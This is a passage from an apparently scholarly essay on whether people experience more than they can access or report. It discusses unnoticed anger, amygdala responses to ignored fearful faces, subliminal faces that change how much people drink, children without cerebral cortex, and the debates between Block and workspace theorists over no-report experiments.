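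Marchetti allows that attention may process some information only partly, in which case it may remain partly unconscious. He also holds that every conscious experience is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. So while Anna was attending to her colleague, she may have experienced him as unpleasant without yet feeling anger. This brings Marchetti's account closer to Frijda's. Both say that the colleague seemed unpleasant to her, but Frijda counts this as an experience of the emotion, whereas Marchetti holds that the emotion requires attention to turn towards the self.

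Marchetti defends the general claim that consciousness requires attention, citing inattentional blindness among other findings. He argues that apparent counterexamples overlook the many forms attention takes. Someone may experience a thing with diffuse rather than focal attention, or without deliberate attention while something else draws attention automatically. He also follows Nelson Cowan and colleagues in distinguishing the control of attention from its focus, which holds about three to five items. They argue that people can be conscious of something without controlling their attention, but not of anything outside its focus.

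The distinction is useful, but it does not help much with Anna. Participants' denials in inattentional blindness studies are also uncertain evidence. If we count diffuse attention as enough for experience, it is hard to describe a case that would refute Marchetti's theory. Anna could have felt her anger during the meeting because she was attending to it diffusely, or not felt it because she wasn't attending to it enough. We could use the theory to predict which of these happened only if we could measure her attention independently of what she says she felt.

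### An emotion put together afterwards

Anna may also have constructed her anger on the way home. Barrett, Mesquita and colleagues argue in *The Experience of Emotion* (2007) that people experience an emotion when they combine affect with what they know about emotions and how they understand the situation. Affect is a constantly changing state that people feel, when they are aware of it, as pleasant or unpleasant and more or less agitated. It becomes an experience of anger when the brain binds it to an object, so that the person feels bad because of what someone did.

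On this account, Anna could have been agitated in the meeting without experiencing anger, and could have honestly blamed her agitation on a lack of time. Later, knowing how she had behaved, she reinterpreted the agitation as anger and projected that interpretation back onto the meeting, rather than discovering an experience that was already complete. This explanation does not require her to have invented a feeling from nothing, because the agitation was already unpleasant.

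Barrett and colleagues also hold that people can in principle report their conscious states, although they may not be able to at a given time. They cite Lambie and Marcel for a different view. The claim that conscious states are reportable in principle is compatible with overflow in the narrow sense, which is only that people feel some things they do not yet have access to.

### Asking sooner and asking differently

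One way to test these explanations is to ask people about their feelings before they have time to reinterpret them. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) studied randomly selected moments of people's inner experience and found that people often experienced feelings directly, but that many moments contained no feelings at all. If a signal in such a study had sounded just after Anna snapped, her description would have been better evidence than what she thought on the way home.

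An experimenter should also ask participants how the other person seemed to them, not only whether they were angry. If Anna's anger was in how her colleague seemed, we would expect her to describe him as hostile or infuriating even while denying that she is angry. To test whether people construct their anger later, the experimenter could give some participants misleading information after the event, such as that they had sounded calm. The table lists the results we would expect from Anna under each explanation.

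| What happened in the meeting | How she would describe her colleague | How she would describe herself | Effect of later being told she had sounded calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She felt anger in how her colleague seemed | Infuriating | Not angry | Small |
| She felt agitated and later understood it as anger | Unpleasant, perhaps | Agitated or stressed | Large |
| She was angry but felt nothing | Possibly more hostile than he was | Not angry | Uncertain |
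| She felt anger but had no access to it | Possibly more hostile than he was | Not angry | Uncertain |

The last two rows are the same because, if Anna could not use the feeling in any judgement, nothing she said at the time would distinguish it from an emotional reaction she did not feel. Either could make her more likely to see hostility in her colleague's face and could leave traces from which she later learned that she had been angry. Physiological measurements would not help either. UCSB describes comparing such measurements with what people say about their emotions. This can reveal that someone who denies being angry has the bodily signs of anger, but Anna would have those signs whether or not she felt the anger.

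Finding out what makes people recognise their own state would be more informative. Winkielman and Schooler mention an unpublished study in which people who had been thinking about themselves caught their minds wandering more often than those who had been thinking about President Obama. A similar exercise might make people quicker to admit to anger. Schooler would expect this because the exercise would help people notice anger they already felt, and Marchetti because it would turn their attention to themselves and they would begin to feel angry. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need evidence of how people felt just before the exercise took effect. Asking them is risky, since attention to a feeling can change it. Winkielman and Schooler note that people who monitor their own pleasure may enjoy an experience less.

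Sounds are easier to test because an experimenter can change a sound before anyone notices it. Suppose a hiss rises slightly in pitch ten seconds before it stops. If people who denied hearing the hiss could later report the rise, they would be using information about the earlier sound, and could not have constructed their whole memory of it from the ending. If they did equally well when a demanding visual task occupied them during the change, faint attention to the hiss would be a less likely explanation. They could still have heard the rise unconsciously and remembered it.

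## Emotional reactions without attention, awareness or cortex

Anna eventually said that she had been angry. In other cases the only evidence of an emotion is a reaction, such as a brain response or a child's laugh, and the person never reports a feeling. A reaction can support overflow only if the person felt something.

### Fearful faces that people ignore

The amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, responds strongly to fearful faces. By 2001 researchers had recorded this response even when a second picture followed the face so quickly that people did not notice the face. But those people were still attending to where the face appeared. Vuilleumier, Armony and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Attention and Emotion on Face Processing in the Human Brain*, tested what happens when people attend somewhere else.

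They scanned 12 people while showing them two faces and two houses for a quarter of a second, arranged in a cross around the centre of the screen. The participants knew whether to attend to the vertical or horizontal arm of the cross, but not whether it would contain faces or houses. They had to say whether the two pictures on that arm were the same. The faces were either both fearful or both neutral.

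The fusiform gyrus, a region that responds to faces, was much less active when people were matching the houses. The left amygdala responded more to fearful faces than to neutral ones, about equally whether people were matching the faces or ignoring them. People also took longer to match the houses when the faces they were ignoring looked afraid (1,002 milliseconds versus 935), so the expression had some effect on their behavior.

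Vuilleumier and colleagues conceded that a harder task might weaken the amygdala's response, but thought this unlikely. A year later, *Neural processing of emotional faces requires attention* (Pessoa, McKenna and colleagues, 2002) reported that a harder task removed it. The researchers showed 21 people a fearful, happy or neutral face at the centre of gaze for a fifth of a second, with a small bar on either side. In some blocks people said whether the face was male or female, and in others whether the bars had a similar tilt. While people judged the bars, the amygdala responded no more to emotional faces than to neutral ones, and its response to any face was not reliably above zero.

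| | Vuilleumier and colleagues | Pessoa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the faces | Around the centre of gaze | At the centre of gaze |
| Task when attending to the faces | Match two faces | Say whether the face is male or female |
| Task when ignoring the faces | Match two houses | Compare the tilt of two bars |
| Accuracy when ignoring the faces (guessing = 50%) | 86% | 64% |
| Stronger amygdala response to ignored fearful faces than to neutral ones? | Yes | No |

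Pessoa and colleagues conclude that the amygdala needs attention to respond to emotional faces, but they changed the task as well as attention. *Amygdala Response to Emotional Stimuli without Awareness* and *Attention and awareness each influence amygdala activity for dynamic bodily expressions* both point out that their participants made a different kind of judgement in each condition, whereas Vuilleumier's volunteers did the same matching task throughout. The second review adds that brain scans of this kind sum up activity over a fairly long period. They could therefore miss a brief early response that does not depend on attention.

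Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, tend to favour Vuilleumier. *Comparison of activation patterns between masking and inattention tasks* (2013) found amygdala activity across 21 studies of inattention, but it included experiments in which people judged a face's sex or age and so attended to the face itself. Qiu, Lei and colleagues excluded those experiments in *Neural activities during the Processing of unattended and unseen emotional faces* (2022). That left only eight studies of unattended faces, with 150 people in all, which together showed a stronger response in the right amygdala to emotional faces than to neutral ones. The eight include Vuilleumier's experiment but not Pessoa's, so the pooled result omits the strongest contrary finding. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagree because their tasks took up different amounts of attention.

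The effect of attention also varies from person to person. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* describes an experiment with a similar arrangement of faces and houses, in which attention made less difference to the left amygdala's response in more anxious people. *Neurophysiological Basis of Emotional Face Perception and Working Memory Load*, a study from 2025, still cites evidence on both sides of the debate. The amygdala can probably respond to faces outside the focus of attention when the main task leaves some attention to spare. But, as with the animals flashed beside a ring of letters, nobody has shown that it would respond with no attention at all.

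We can't tell from this whether people felt anything, because neither team asked them. Vuilleumier and colleagues did ask 40 other people, who performed the matching task outside the scanner, about the faces they had seen on the last trial. People were right about the expression 85 per cent of the time for faces they had been matching, but only 45 per cent for faces they had been ignoring. If half of the 40 answered about ignored faces, as the percentages suggest, then nine out of 20 were right, with a margin of error running from about 23 to 68 per cent. A test this small could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Nartker and her colleagues found in people who denied noticing a red line.

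Someone might also feel uneasy without being able to say that a face looked afraid. But in the scans, a region at the tip of the left temporal lobe, next to the amygdala, responded to fearful faces only when people attended to them. Vuilleumier and colleagues note that seizures involving this region can produce a feeling of fear. This hints that the amygdala reacted to the ignored faces without people feeling anything, although the region may do other things outside seizures. Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps found that people with a damaged amygdala report ordinary moods in daily life. If people can have feelings without a working amygdala, amygdala activity is a poor sign that someone is feeling something.

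### Hidden faces and a drink

In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) had 39 students say whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, which is too short for most people to notice. The first eight of these hidden faces were neutral, and the next eight were all happy, all angry or all neutral. The students then rated their mood and arousal and poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked. Some did the rating first and others the pouring.

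The hidden faces affected students who had said at the start that they were thirsty. The table gives the researchers' estimates for a student whose thirst was one standard deviation above average.

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drank | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, but their mood was slightly worse, though not reliably so. In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip, rated the drink and described their mood using 20 words such as "excited" and "irritable". Among thirsty students who rated the drink first, those shown happy faces would pay 38 cents for a can, compared with 10 cents for those shown angry faces. Again, their reported mood did not differ.

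The students probably could not see the hidden faces. When asked which of two faces had just flashed, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* treats this test as critical to the researchers' claim. But even if a few students glimpsed a face, that would not explain why their drinking changed and their mood did not.

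In *Unconscious emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge (2004) conclude that an emotion can be "genuinely unconscious". They mean that the hidden faces produced a good or bad reaction that was strong enough to change the students' behaviour, but that the students could not feel even when they tried. This is a stronger claim than that people can be unaware of what caused a feeling, which most psychologists accept.

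The philosopher Demian Whiting replied in 2007 that the students may have felt a change too slight or too brief for them to reflect on, and so failed to report it. The 2005 paper itself acknowledges that a change of mood may have gone undetected. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, consciousness, and social behavior*, still argue for "unfelt" emotion, but accept that distinguishing it from an unreported feeling will take better methods, such as training people to introspect.

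The second experiment gives Whiting some support. The hidden faces changed the price only for students who rated the drink straight away. Those who filled in the mood questionnaire first offered about the same price after happy and angry faces, so the reaction had apparently worn off by the time they finished. A feeling could also have worn off before they had worked through all 20 words. This explanation is less convincing for the first experiment, where some students rated their mood immediately and answered only two questions.

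The experiments were also too small to show that mood stayed the same. In the second, the average mood score was 1.18 after happy faces and 1.14 after angry ones, but the true difference could plausibly have been as large as a quarter of a point. That would be substantial, because the students' scores, once adjusted for their earlier mood, varied by only about a third of a point. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) repeated the procedure with 50 students and showed the emotional faces for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. The faces influenced drinking at both durations and again had no detectable effect on mood, but the researchers acknowledge that larger samples are needed to show that there is no effect.

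A third possibility is that the students felt something about the drink. Thirsty students in the second experiment said they wanted about half a cup after happy faces, instead of one or two sips. If the faces made the drink seem more or less appealing, the students may have felt the effect in the way Frijda describes, without regarding it as part of their mood. However, they did not rate the drink as more delicious, so whatever changed was closer to wanting than to enjoyment. If they felt it as wanting, they had access to the feeling, since they could report how much they wanted.

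Of these three possible accounts, only Whiting's could support overflow, because on his account the students briefly felt something they could not report. None of the three bears directly on whether feelings need attention, because the hidden faces appeared where the students were looking and attending, and the picture that followed kept them from noticing the faces.

### Whether a feeling can be unfelt

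Tullmann (2020), in *The Case for Unfelt Feelings*, takes Winkielman and Berridge's conclusion further. Many philosophers accept that an emotion can be unconscious, because they think emotions include judgements or bodily changes as well as feelings. Tullmann argues that the feeling itself, the quality that makes anger different from joy, can also be unconscious.

Tullmann defines a feeling as a current mental state that consists of or causes a bodily change, where the change influences thought or behaviour and the state has a suitable basis in the brain. This definition does not require the feeling to be conscious. Tullmann then looks for states that fit the definition but that the person is unaware of, and counts the drinkers' reaction as a likely example.

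Jesse Prinz gives another example. A passenger who is afraid of flying grips the armrests as the plane takes off. A friend tells a funny story, and the passenger becomes absorbed in it and briefly forgets the fear. When the story ends, the passenger is terrified again and notices that they have been gripping the armrests all along. Tullmann considers two explanations, that the fear went away and came back or that it continued unconsciously. Only the second explains why the passenger never relaxed.

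But a tight grip could outlast the fear that caused it, as a pounding heart does. Or the passenger may have kept feeling afraid while attending to the story, and that fear would be an experience outside focal attention. Tullmann's evidence does not rule this out, because the passenger's hands would look the same either way.

The conclusion also depends too heavily on the definition, which would count a worry that quickens someone's pulse and makes them hurry as a feeling, even if there had never been anything it was like to have it. Tullmann replies that it begs the question to insist that feelings must be conscious. That is fair, but a definition that leaves the question open cannot show that a state people are unaware of has a felt quality. Tullmann also warns that denying that the drinkers were in an emotional state risks treating emotions as by-products that never influence what people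 do. But someone can hold that the hidden faces affected drinking without producing a feeling and still believe that feelings affect behaviour on other occasions.

Even if Tullmann is right, the drinkers did not experience more than they could access, because an unfelt feeling is not an experience. The argument is instead a problem for defenders of overflow, because if a reaction can have all the outward signs of emotion while nothing is felt, those signs are weaker evidence of experience in people who cannot say what they feel.

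### Children without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral cortex is missing from birth and fluid fills the space, while the brainstem is largely intact. Doctors have often assumed that affected children are in a vegetative state, awake but not aware of anything. In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described five such children, aged from ten months to five years, after spending a week on an outing with them and their families. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when displeased. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. Some could kick hanging trinkets to make a noise or press a switch to start a toy.

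These observations suggest an argument for overflow from bodily feelings rather than the details of a visual display. The children's joy and distress are experiences. The children have no cognitive access to them, because reasoning, report and the deliberate control of action depend on the cortex they lack. Affect can therefore be felt without cognitive access. If this is right, the children would be real cases close to the brain-damaged animal Block imagined.

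**Remaining cortex.** The children usually have some cortex left, often at the back of the brain, and it might produce their experiences or give them some access. Merker pointed out that their abilities do not match the cortex that remains. They tend to hear better than they see, although more visual than auditory cortex usually survives. This is good evidence that they do not need auditory cortex to respond to a voice, but it doesn't show that the surviving tissue contributes nothing to their feelings. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare each child's scans with their behaviour and test whether the remaining tissue works.

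**Laughter as a reflex.** Some adults with brain damage laugh or cry uncontrollably without feeling amused or sad, so the brain can produce the expression without the feeling. A child's laughter at a favourite tune or a familiar voice is harder to dismiss as a reflex, because it depends on what the child has learned. But the drink experiments suggest that learned and flexible behaviour can also change without any reported change in feeling.

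The families do not share these doubts. Wrisley, in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, describes a granddaughter who lived to the age of four and showed love, and asks how there could be emotion without consciousness. A reader replied that if access can occur without experience, responding to the world does not prove that someone has experiences. This reply is a particular problem for defenders of overflow, because they hold that access and experience are different things.

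Aleman and Merker (2014) asked 108 primary caregivers of children with hydranencephaly about behaviour that might indirectly indicate whether the children are conscious. The survey covers far more children than Merker could observe himself, and people who look after a child every day notice reactions that a doctor would miss in a short appointment. But caregivers are inclined to see feelings in the child's behaviour. It would be useful to have strangers judge recordings without knowing what had just happened to the child, although this too could establish only how the children behave.

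*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, a post on a philosophy blog, proposes a test that does not rely on expressions. It suggests that if the children's sleep has distinct phases like the dreaming and non-dreaming sleep of healthy people, that would be evidence that they have experiences. But circuits in the brainstem drive the rapid eye movements and limp muscles of dreaming sleep, and the children still have a brainstem, so they could show the usual phases of sleep without dreaming.

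The psychoanalyst and neuropsychologist Mark Solms has a more general reason for thinking the children have feelings. Solms (2012) treats affect as a basic form of experience and holds that a creature can be happy or sad without being able to recognise that it is. He cites, among other evidence, animals' reactions to electrical stimulation deep in the brain, which can reward or punish them as food or pain would. In a recorded talk, *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms*, Solms (2022) again presents hydranencephalic children as evidence that affect is the foundation of consciousness and is always conscious.

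If affect is always conscious, Tullmann's unfelt feelings are impossible, and the drinkers' reaction must have been either felt or not affect at all. We would still need to know whether the children's laughter expresses affect in Solms's sense or a reaction that only resembles it. The stimulation experiments leave a similar question open, because an animal could learn to seek the stimulation without enjoying it.

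**Whether the children lack access.** If the children do feel joy, they may also have access to it. A child who presses a switch because they expect it to play a tune is using information to get something they want. This looks like a simple form of access, which for Block does not require speech. If the child has only formed a habit, there may be no access, but habits are also weaker evidence of feeling. Stronger behavioural evidence that a child feels something therefore makes it harder to maintain that they have no access to it.

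Defenders of the argument can reply that the children have a different kind of access, which we might call affective access, in which a feeling guides their reactions directly without being available for reasoning or report. This would explain the children's behavior while still allowing them to have experiences without cognitive access. But the hidden faces also guided how much the students drank without becoming reportable, and the students may have felt nothing. Affective access therefore can't distinguish felt states from unfelt ones, and defenders need other evidence that the children's states are felt.

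It is also unclear whether the children lack attention. The superior colliculi, two small structures at the top of the brainstem, help turn the eyes and head towards things that matter. In Vuilleumier's experiment, the colliculi responded more to fearful faces whether or not people were matching the faces. If selecting one thing over others is enough for attention, a child who turns towards a familiar voice is attending to it, so any pleasure the child feels in hearing it is not an example of experience without attention.

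Prinz's theory ties attention to working memory, so turning towards a voice would count as attention only if the children have some form of working memory. If they have none, Prinz would have to say that they feel nothing, however happy they look. That would be a serious problem for his theory if we had independent evidence of their feelings, but at present the evidence is their laughter and crying, which his theory would explain as occurring without feeling.

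Even if the children have experiences without cognitive access, it doesn't follow that healthy people do. In a healthy brain, the cortex and brainstem are closely connected, and people may have access to every feeling that the brainstem helps to produce. The argument would also need evidence that some of these feelings don't enter the workspace in people who have one.

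## Can an experiment tell unaccessed experience from unconscious processing?

Children without most of their cortex cannot say what they feel, and people who glance at a crowded display can describe only the part that reaches the systems for report. In both cases researchers have to infer experience from behaviour, and critics can attribute the same behaviour to unconscious processing. To settle the matter, researchers would need a sign of experience that does not depend on access. Block calls the difficulty of finding one the methodological puzzle of consciousness research.

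### The methodological puzzle

Suppose researchers want to know which brain activity amounts to the experience of seeing a face. They would start with people who are sure they see one, and look for activity that all of them share. If they then found the same activity in someone like G.K., whose brain had processed a face he denied seeing, they still could not tell whether that activity was enough for experience. Everyone in the clear cases also had access, so the experience might require the machinery of access too.

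Replacing spoken reports with other signs does not help much. Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded as a healthy person's would. Block counts this as fallible evidence of consciousness, because she apparently did something deliberately. But she had to understand the instruction and act on it, so she had access too.

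Some theorists conclude that access is part of what experience is. Others, including the philosopher David Chalmers, think researchers could never definitely establish that experience occurs without access. Block rejects both views. He also distinguishes what causes a thing from what makes it up. For example, bananas need light to grow, but light is not an ingredient of a banana. His 2007 argument is meant to show only that access is not an ingredient of experience, and it leaves open whether some access is needed to cause experience.

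### The fit between psychology and neuroscience

Block proposes looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including evidence about the brain. He compares this to measuring the moon's diameter. Different techniques give slightly different results, and astronomers have no perfect measurement to check them against. But they can model how each technique goes wrong and how the diameter itself might vary, then test those models. Similarly, researchers don't need a direct test for unaccessed experience if a theory that includes it explains more than its rivals. Block admits that the comparison is imperfect, because hardly anyone thinks the moon's size depends on how we measure it, while many people are tempted to think this about experience.

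The psychological half of his argument is the large capacity he sees in Sperling's experiments with letters and later ones with rectangles. The other half concerns which parts of the brain are involved. In monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep firing while the animal holds something in mind. Monkeys with damage there do badly when they have to wait before responding, but not when they can respond at once. In people, frontal injuries do not seem to dim the brightness or colour they see. What people see appears to depend more on areas towards the back of the brain. For example, people with damage on both sides to a region that probably includes area V5 see movement as a series of stills.

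Block then describes how groups of neurons that represent different things compete in the sensory areas. The winners set off activity at the front of the brain that puts their content into the workspace, but some losers may be almost as strong. If the losers also produce experience, the brain has a mechanism by which people could experience more than the workspace holds. The brain would have no such mechanism if experience also required activity in the workspace. Block calls this fit a mesh and treats it as a reason to believe that the losers produce experience.

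A 2007 experiment by Kouider and colleagues suggests that strong losers exist. People looked for a word in capitals and ignored a lower-case word that came before it. When no mask came directly before or after the lower-case word, it strongly activated visual areas but did not trigger the frontal activity that Block associates with winning. People said they were aware of this word but could hardly identify it. They therefore had access to the fact that a word was there, but the experiment does not show whether they experienced its particular letters.

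The mesh also fits the critics' account. Dehaene and his colleagues agree that losing groups can be strong, and call such states preconscious. On their view, the losing groups explain why a cue can retrieve so many letters, and there is no additional experience to explain. Block objects that they assume the answer if they call these states unconscious only because people cannot report them. The objection is fair, but Block's own argument assumes that people experience nearly all the letters, which the critics don't grant.

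Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, finds the same problem in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's more systematic version of Block's approach. Shea proposed collecting many possible signs of consciousness, such as certain brain rhythms and kinds of learning, and checking which tend to occur together. If they formed two clusters, one might correspond to experience and the other to access. Phillips answers that one cluster might instead correspond to preconscious processing, and the other to experience and access together. He also doubts that researchers could agree on which cases to start from, because some count people as conscious of something only if they say they are, while others count anyone who does better than guessing.

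### Feedback within the visual areas

Block thinks a losing group must be strong and take part in a feedback loop to produce experience. He shares the idea about feedback with Lamme, the neuroscientist whose laboratory ran the experiments on fragile memory. According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals first pass forward from earlier to later sensory areas. Experience arises when later areas send signals back and the earlier areas respond by sending signals forward again, which amplifies the signals.

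These loops can stay within the visual areas, where they cannot directly control speech or action, or extend to the frontal and parietal areas that control both. Lamme and the workspace theorists agree on most of this sequence but disagree about where experience begins.

| Activity in the brain | Lamme | Dehaene and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signals only pass forward | No experience | No experience |
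| Loops form within the visual areas | Experience without access | Preconscious processing, without experience |
| Loops extend to frontal and parietal areas | Experience with access | Experience with access |

Experiments with magnetic pulses to the scalp support the claim that feedback matters. A pulse over V5 makes people see moving flashes. When Pascual-Leone and Walsh added a pulse over V1, the first visual area of the cortex, about 50 milliseconds later, people said the flashes were mostly stationary. A signal takes about that long to travel back from V5 to V1, so the second pulse probably interrupted this feedback. Silvanto and colleagues showed people moving dots and found the moment at which a pulse over V5 disrupted their perception of the movement. A pulse over V1 also disrupted it if delivered 50 milliseconds earlier, when the signal was travelling to V5, or 50 milliseconds later,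 when it was travelling back.

These results suggest that people need feedback to see this kind of motion. They don't show that feedback within the visual areas is enough, because the participants reported what they saw and so had access to it. Block predicts that the letters people do not access in Sperling's experiment also produce feedback loops. A workspace theorist could accept that prediction and call the loops preconscious.

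Lamme does not expect reports to settle the question. A patient whose brain hemispheres are no longer connected may say he does not see something on his left, yet draw it with his left hand. Lamme thinks our verdict on whether the patient saw it depends on how closely we assume consciousness is tied to language. He therefore wants to define consciousness as recurrent processing. According to Block, Lamme claims only that this definition is the one way to make the study of consciousness scientific, not that it is correct. But a workspace theorist could define consciousness as global broadcast for the same reason, and we could not learn from either definition whether there is anything it is like to see an uncued letter.

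### Experience that could never show itself

In 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued that the idea of experience without access is unscientific. If an experience were cut off from everything a person could say, do or remember, no experiment could confirm or refute it.

Overflow theorists can answer that they do not believe in experience without any function. Any letter in Sperling's display becomes reportable if the right tone sounds, so every letter can influence behaviour even though most never do. Phillips adds that Cohen and Dennett count emotional reactions as evidence of experience, and an emotional reaction is not cognitive access. He concludes that their argument applies at most to experience without any function, which is a much stronger idea than experience without access.

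This reply answers the objection that no evidence could bear on unaccessed experience, but it doesn't supply that evidence, because what people experienced before the tone is still disputed. Amir and colleagues based the requirements for their experiment with the hiss partly on Cohen and Dennett's article, but they still could not rule out unconscious hearing.

Phillips argues that the puzzle also affects evidence against overflow, such as the experiment in which a late cue helped people see a faint patch of stripes. The cue mainly reduced the number of trials on which people said they had seen nothing. Sergent and colleagues reasoned that if the cue had only improved people's memory of a patch they had already seen, it would have raised low visibility ratings instead. But perhaps a patch enters memory either completely or not at all. People who had experienced the patch but failed to store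 it would then say they had seen nothing. Similarly, people who did not notice colours changing places in the uncued rows may have experienced the colours without storing them for comparison. Bronfman and colleagues had said that the individual colours do not reach durable memory, so they should have expected people to miss the change.

### Experiments without reports

Many researchers have tried to make progress on this question with experiments in which people don't have to report what they see. They often use binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. Early brain scans showed strong activity in frontal areas when the experience switched. But people in those experiments were also noticing and reporting the switches, which could explain the frontal activity.

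Frässle and colleagues used eye movements to track what people saw without asking them to report it. They showed one eye a grating moving left and the other a grating moving right. The eyes drift in the direction of the motion a person sees and then jerk back, and the researchers checked that these movements matched what people reported. They then scanned people who had no task and used their eye movements to tell when their experience switched from one grating to the other. Without reports, the differences in prefrontal activity were small compared with those in areas further back. The researchers concluded that frontal activity relates to introspection and action rather than perception.

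However, other researchers who placed electrodes in monkeys' prefrontal cortex could tell which of two rival patterns a monkey was seeing, even though the monkey had never learned to report it. In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block replies that the monkeys may have been thinking about the patterns. They spent hours watching gratings move up and down with nothing to do but keep their eyes still. If a monkey thinks about upward motion whenever it sees upward motion, the electrodes may be detecting the thought. Cohen (2024) accepts that this "bored monkey problem" limits all experiments without reports, because people with little to do may silently name or remember what they see.

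Mudrik and colleagues conclude from such studies that frontal activity usually drops considerably when participants don't have to report, but that in most of the studies some frontal areas remain linked with conscious vision. Block's objection makes it hard to say whether the remaining activity is part of the experience or comes from thinking about it.

### Switches that people do not notice

Block's solution is to find changes in experience that don't prompt any thoughts of their own. He thinks Jan Brascamp and colleagues did this in 2015. They showed each eye a pattern of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. People easily noticed when their experience switched from one pattern to the other if the dots differed in colour between the eyes, but when all the dots were the same colour, they could not reliably tell these switches from the ordinary changes of direction.

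The experience still seemed to switch. When the researchers showed one eye more dots than the other, people tended to report the density of one pattern rather than a blend. The researchers detected frontal activity linked to the switches when the colours differed, but not when they were the same. Block takes this as some evidence that frontal areas respond to noticing a change and are not needed for the changed experience, though he concedes that the scans may have missed fine differences in frontal activity. He describes the unnoticed switches as accessible but mostly not accessed.

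Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020), point out that people could still think about the dots. The researchers compared periods with and without a switch, and the dots kept changing direction in both. A three-second period would contain about ten ordinary changes, each looking much like a switch. If people thought about the changes, or if their frontal areas helped produce the experience of them, one extra switch would make little difference, so workspace theorists would also expect the scans to show no difference.

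Phillips and Morales think this problem affects the whole approach. Experimenters cannot stop people from thinking, so at best they can arrange for people to think the same things in both conditions. That requires conditions that people cannot tell apart in the relevant way. But such conditions look the same, so theories that place experience at the front of the brain and those that place it at the back both predict the same frontal activity.

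In his reply, *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem*, Block says that moving dots do not naturally invite thought, since they have no ready description as a face does. He also denies that rivalry switches are like ordinary changes. In rivalry, the neurons that represent one pattern gradually tire until those representing the other take over. If the frontal areas contained the experience, the same weakening and strengthening should occur there and make a switch look different from an ordinary change.

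The second point is an advance because it gives the two kinds of theory different predictions. But a workspace might receive only the winning pattern and update it the same way whatever caused the change, so the tiring would not show up there. The scans may also have been too coarse to detect it, as Block had acknowledged. Block's claim that the two patterns differ in experience but not noticeably also assumes a distinction between experience and noticing that his opponents may not accept.

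Phillips had raised a further difficulty in 2018. Scans of this kind show what differs between two conditions. Some frontal activity could be necessary for every experience, whatever its content, just as a television needs power to show any picture. That activity would be the same before and after a switch, so subtracting one scan from the other would remove it.

### A joint test of two theories

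In 2025 the Cogitate collaboration published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, using predictions that supporters of each theory had agreed on in advance. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with information that a system differentiates and integrates, which its supporters locate mainly at the back of the cortex. The 256 participants saw clearly visible pictures for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain will last as long as the picture. Workspace theory predicts a brief burst in frontal and parietal areas when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Mudrik and colleagues report that this and related experiments support both predictions, except that the bursts came mostly when the picture appeared.

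The participants presumably went on seeing each picture until it vanished, so a sensory theorist could say that their experience outlasted the activity in the workspace. A workspace theorist could answer that the picture remained available until something replaced it, even without a continuous burst of activity. Either way, the experiment can't show whether people have unaccessed experience, because the pictures were easy to see and the participants could have described them at any time.

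### One consciousness with two conditions

Mudrik and colleagues think that such mixed results call for a different framework. They draw an analogy with a dispute about colour vision, in which one theory held that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor and the other that the visual system codes colours as opposing pairs. Both turned out to be right, but about different stages of processing. Similarly, they suggest, sensory theories explain how the brain organises information so that it could be experienced in a particular way, and cognitive theories explain how that information becomes accessed. In their view, a state is conscious only if its information is both organised in the right way and accessed, so organised information that is not accessed is unconscious.

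It follows that people can experience more than they report, but not more than they access. Limits of memory or language may keep them from describing content they have accessed. Someone may name four of Sperling's letters and insist on having seen the whole display, and Mudrik and her colleagues don't think the first report refutes the second. Phillips describes Carruthers's account of how access could be this rich. Carruthers thinks the brain can broadcast much more while signals are still arriving from the eyes than it can later hold in working memory.

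How far this conflicts with Block depends on what counts as access. Mudrik and colleagues don't specify a mechanism and require only that the information can influence thought or behaviour at least minimally. An uncued letter might meet that standard, since the right tone would let it influence a report. The new framework therefore rules out overflow in Block's narrow sense only if access means presence in the workspace.

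Phillips makes a similar point in his 2026 letter defending Block. He notes that Mudrik and her colleagues call a state unconscious if it is cut off from any possible influence on behaviour, but that Block never claimed that experiences without access are cut off in that way. He also denies that Block was confused, because Block's question can easily be restated as whether a state can meet the condition for experience without meeting the condition for access.

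Phillips says that Mudrik and her colleagues have revived a different distinction, from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, between what makes an experience the particular experience it is and what makes it an experience at all. They assign the first to sensory organisation and the second to access. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". Sensory theorists will not agree to it, because they hold that sensory processing can explain both aspects of experience.

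Lamme's definition is no more neutral, since it makes experience without access possible by stipulation. But some of the practical advice from Mudrik and colleagues doesn't depend on their definition. They suggest comparing theories of access with each other, and theories of sensory organisation with each other, instead of testing a theory of access against a theory of sensory organisation. Researchers on either side could do this, and a more exact account of access would clarify what overflow theorists are claiming.

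### What better methods could achieve

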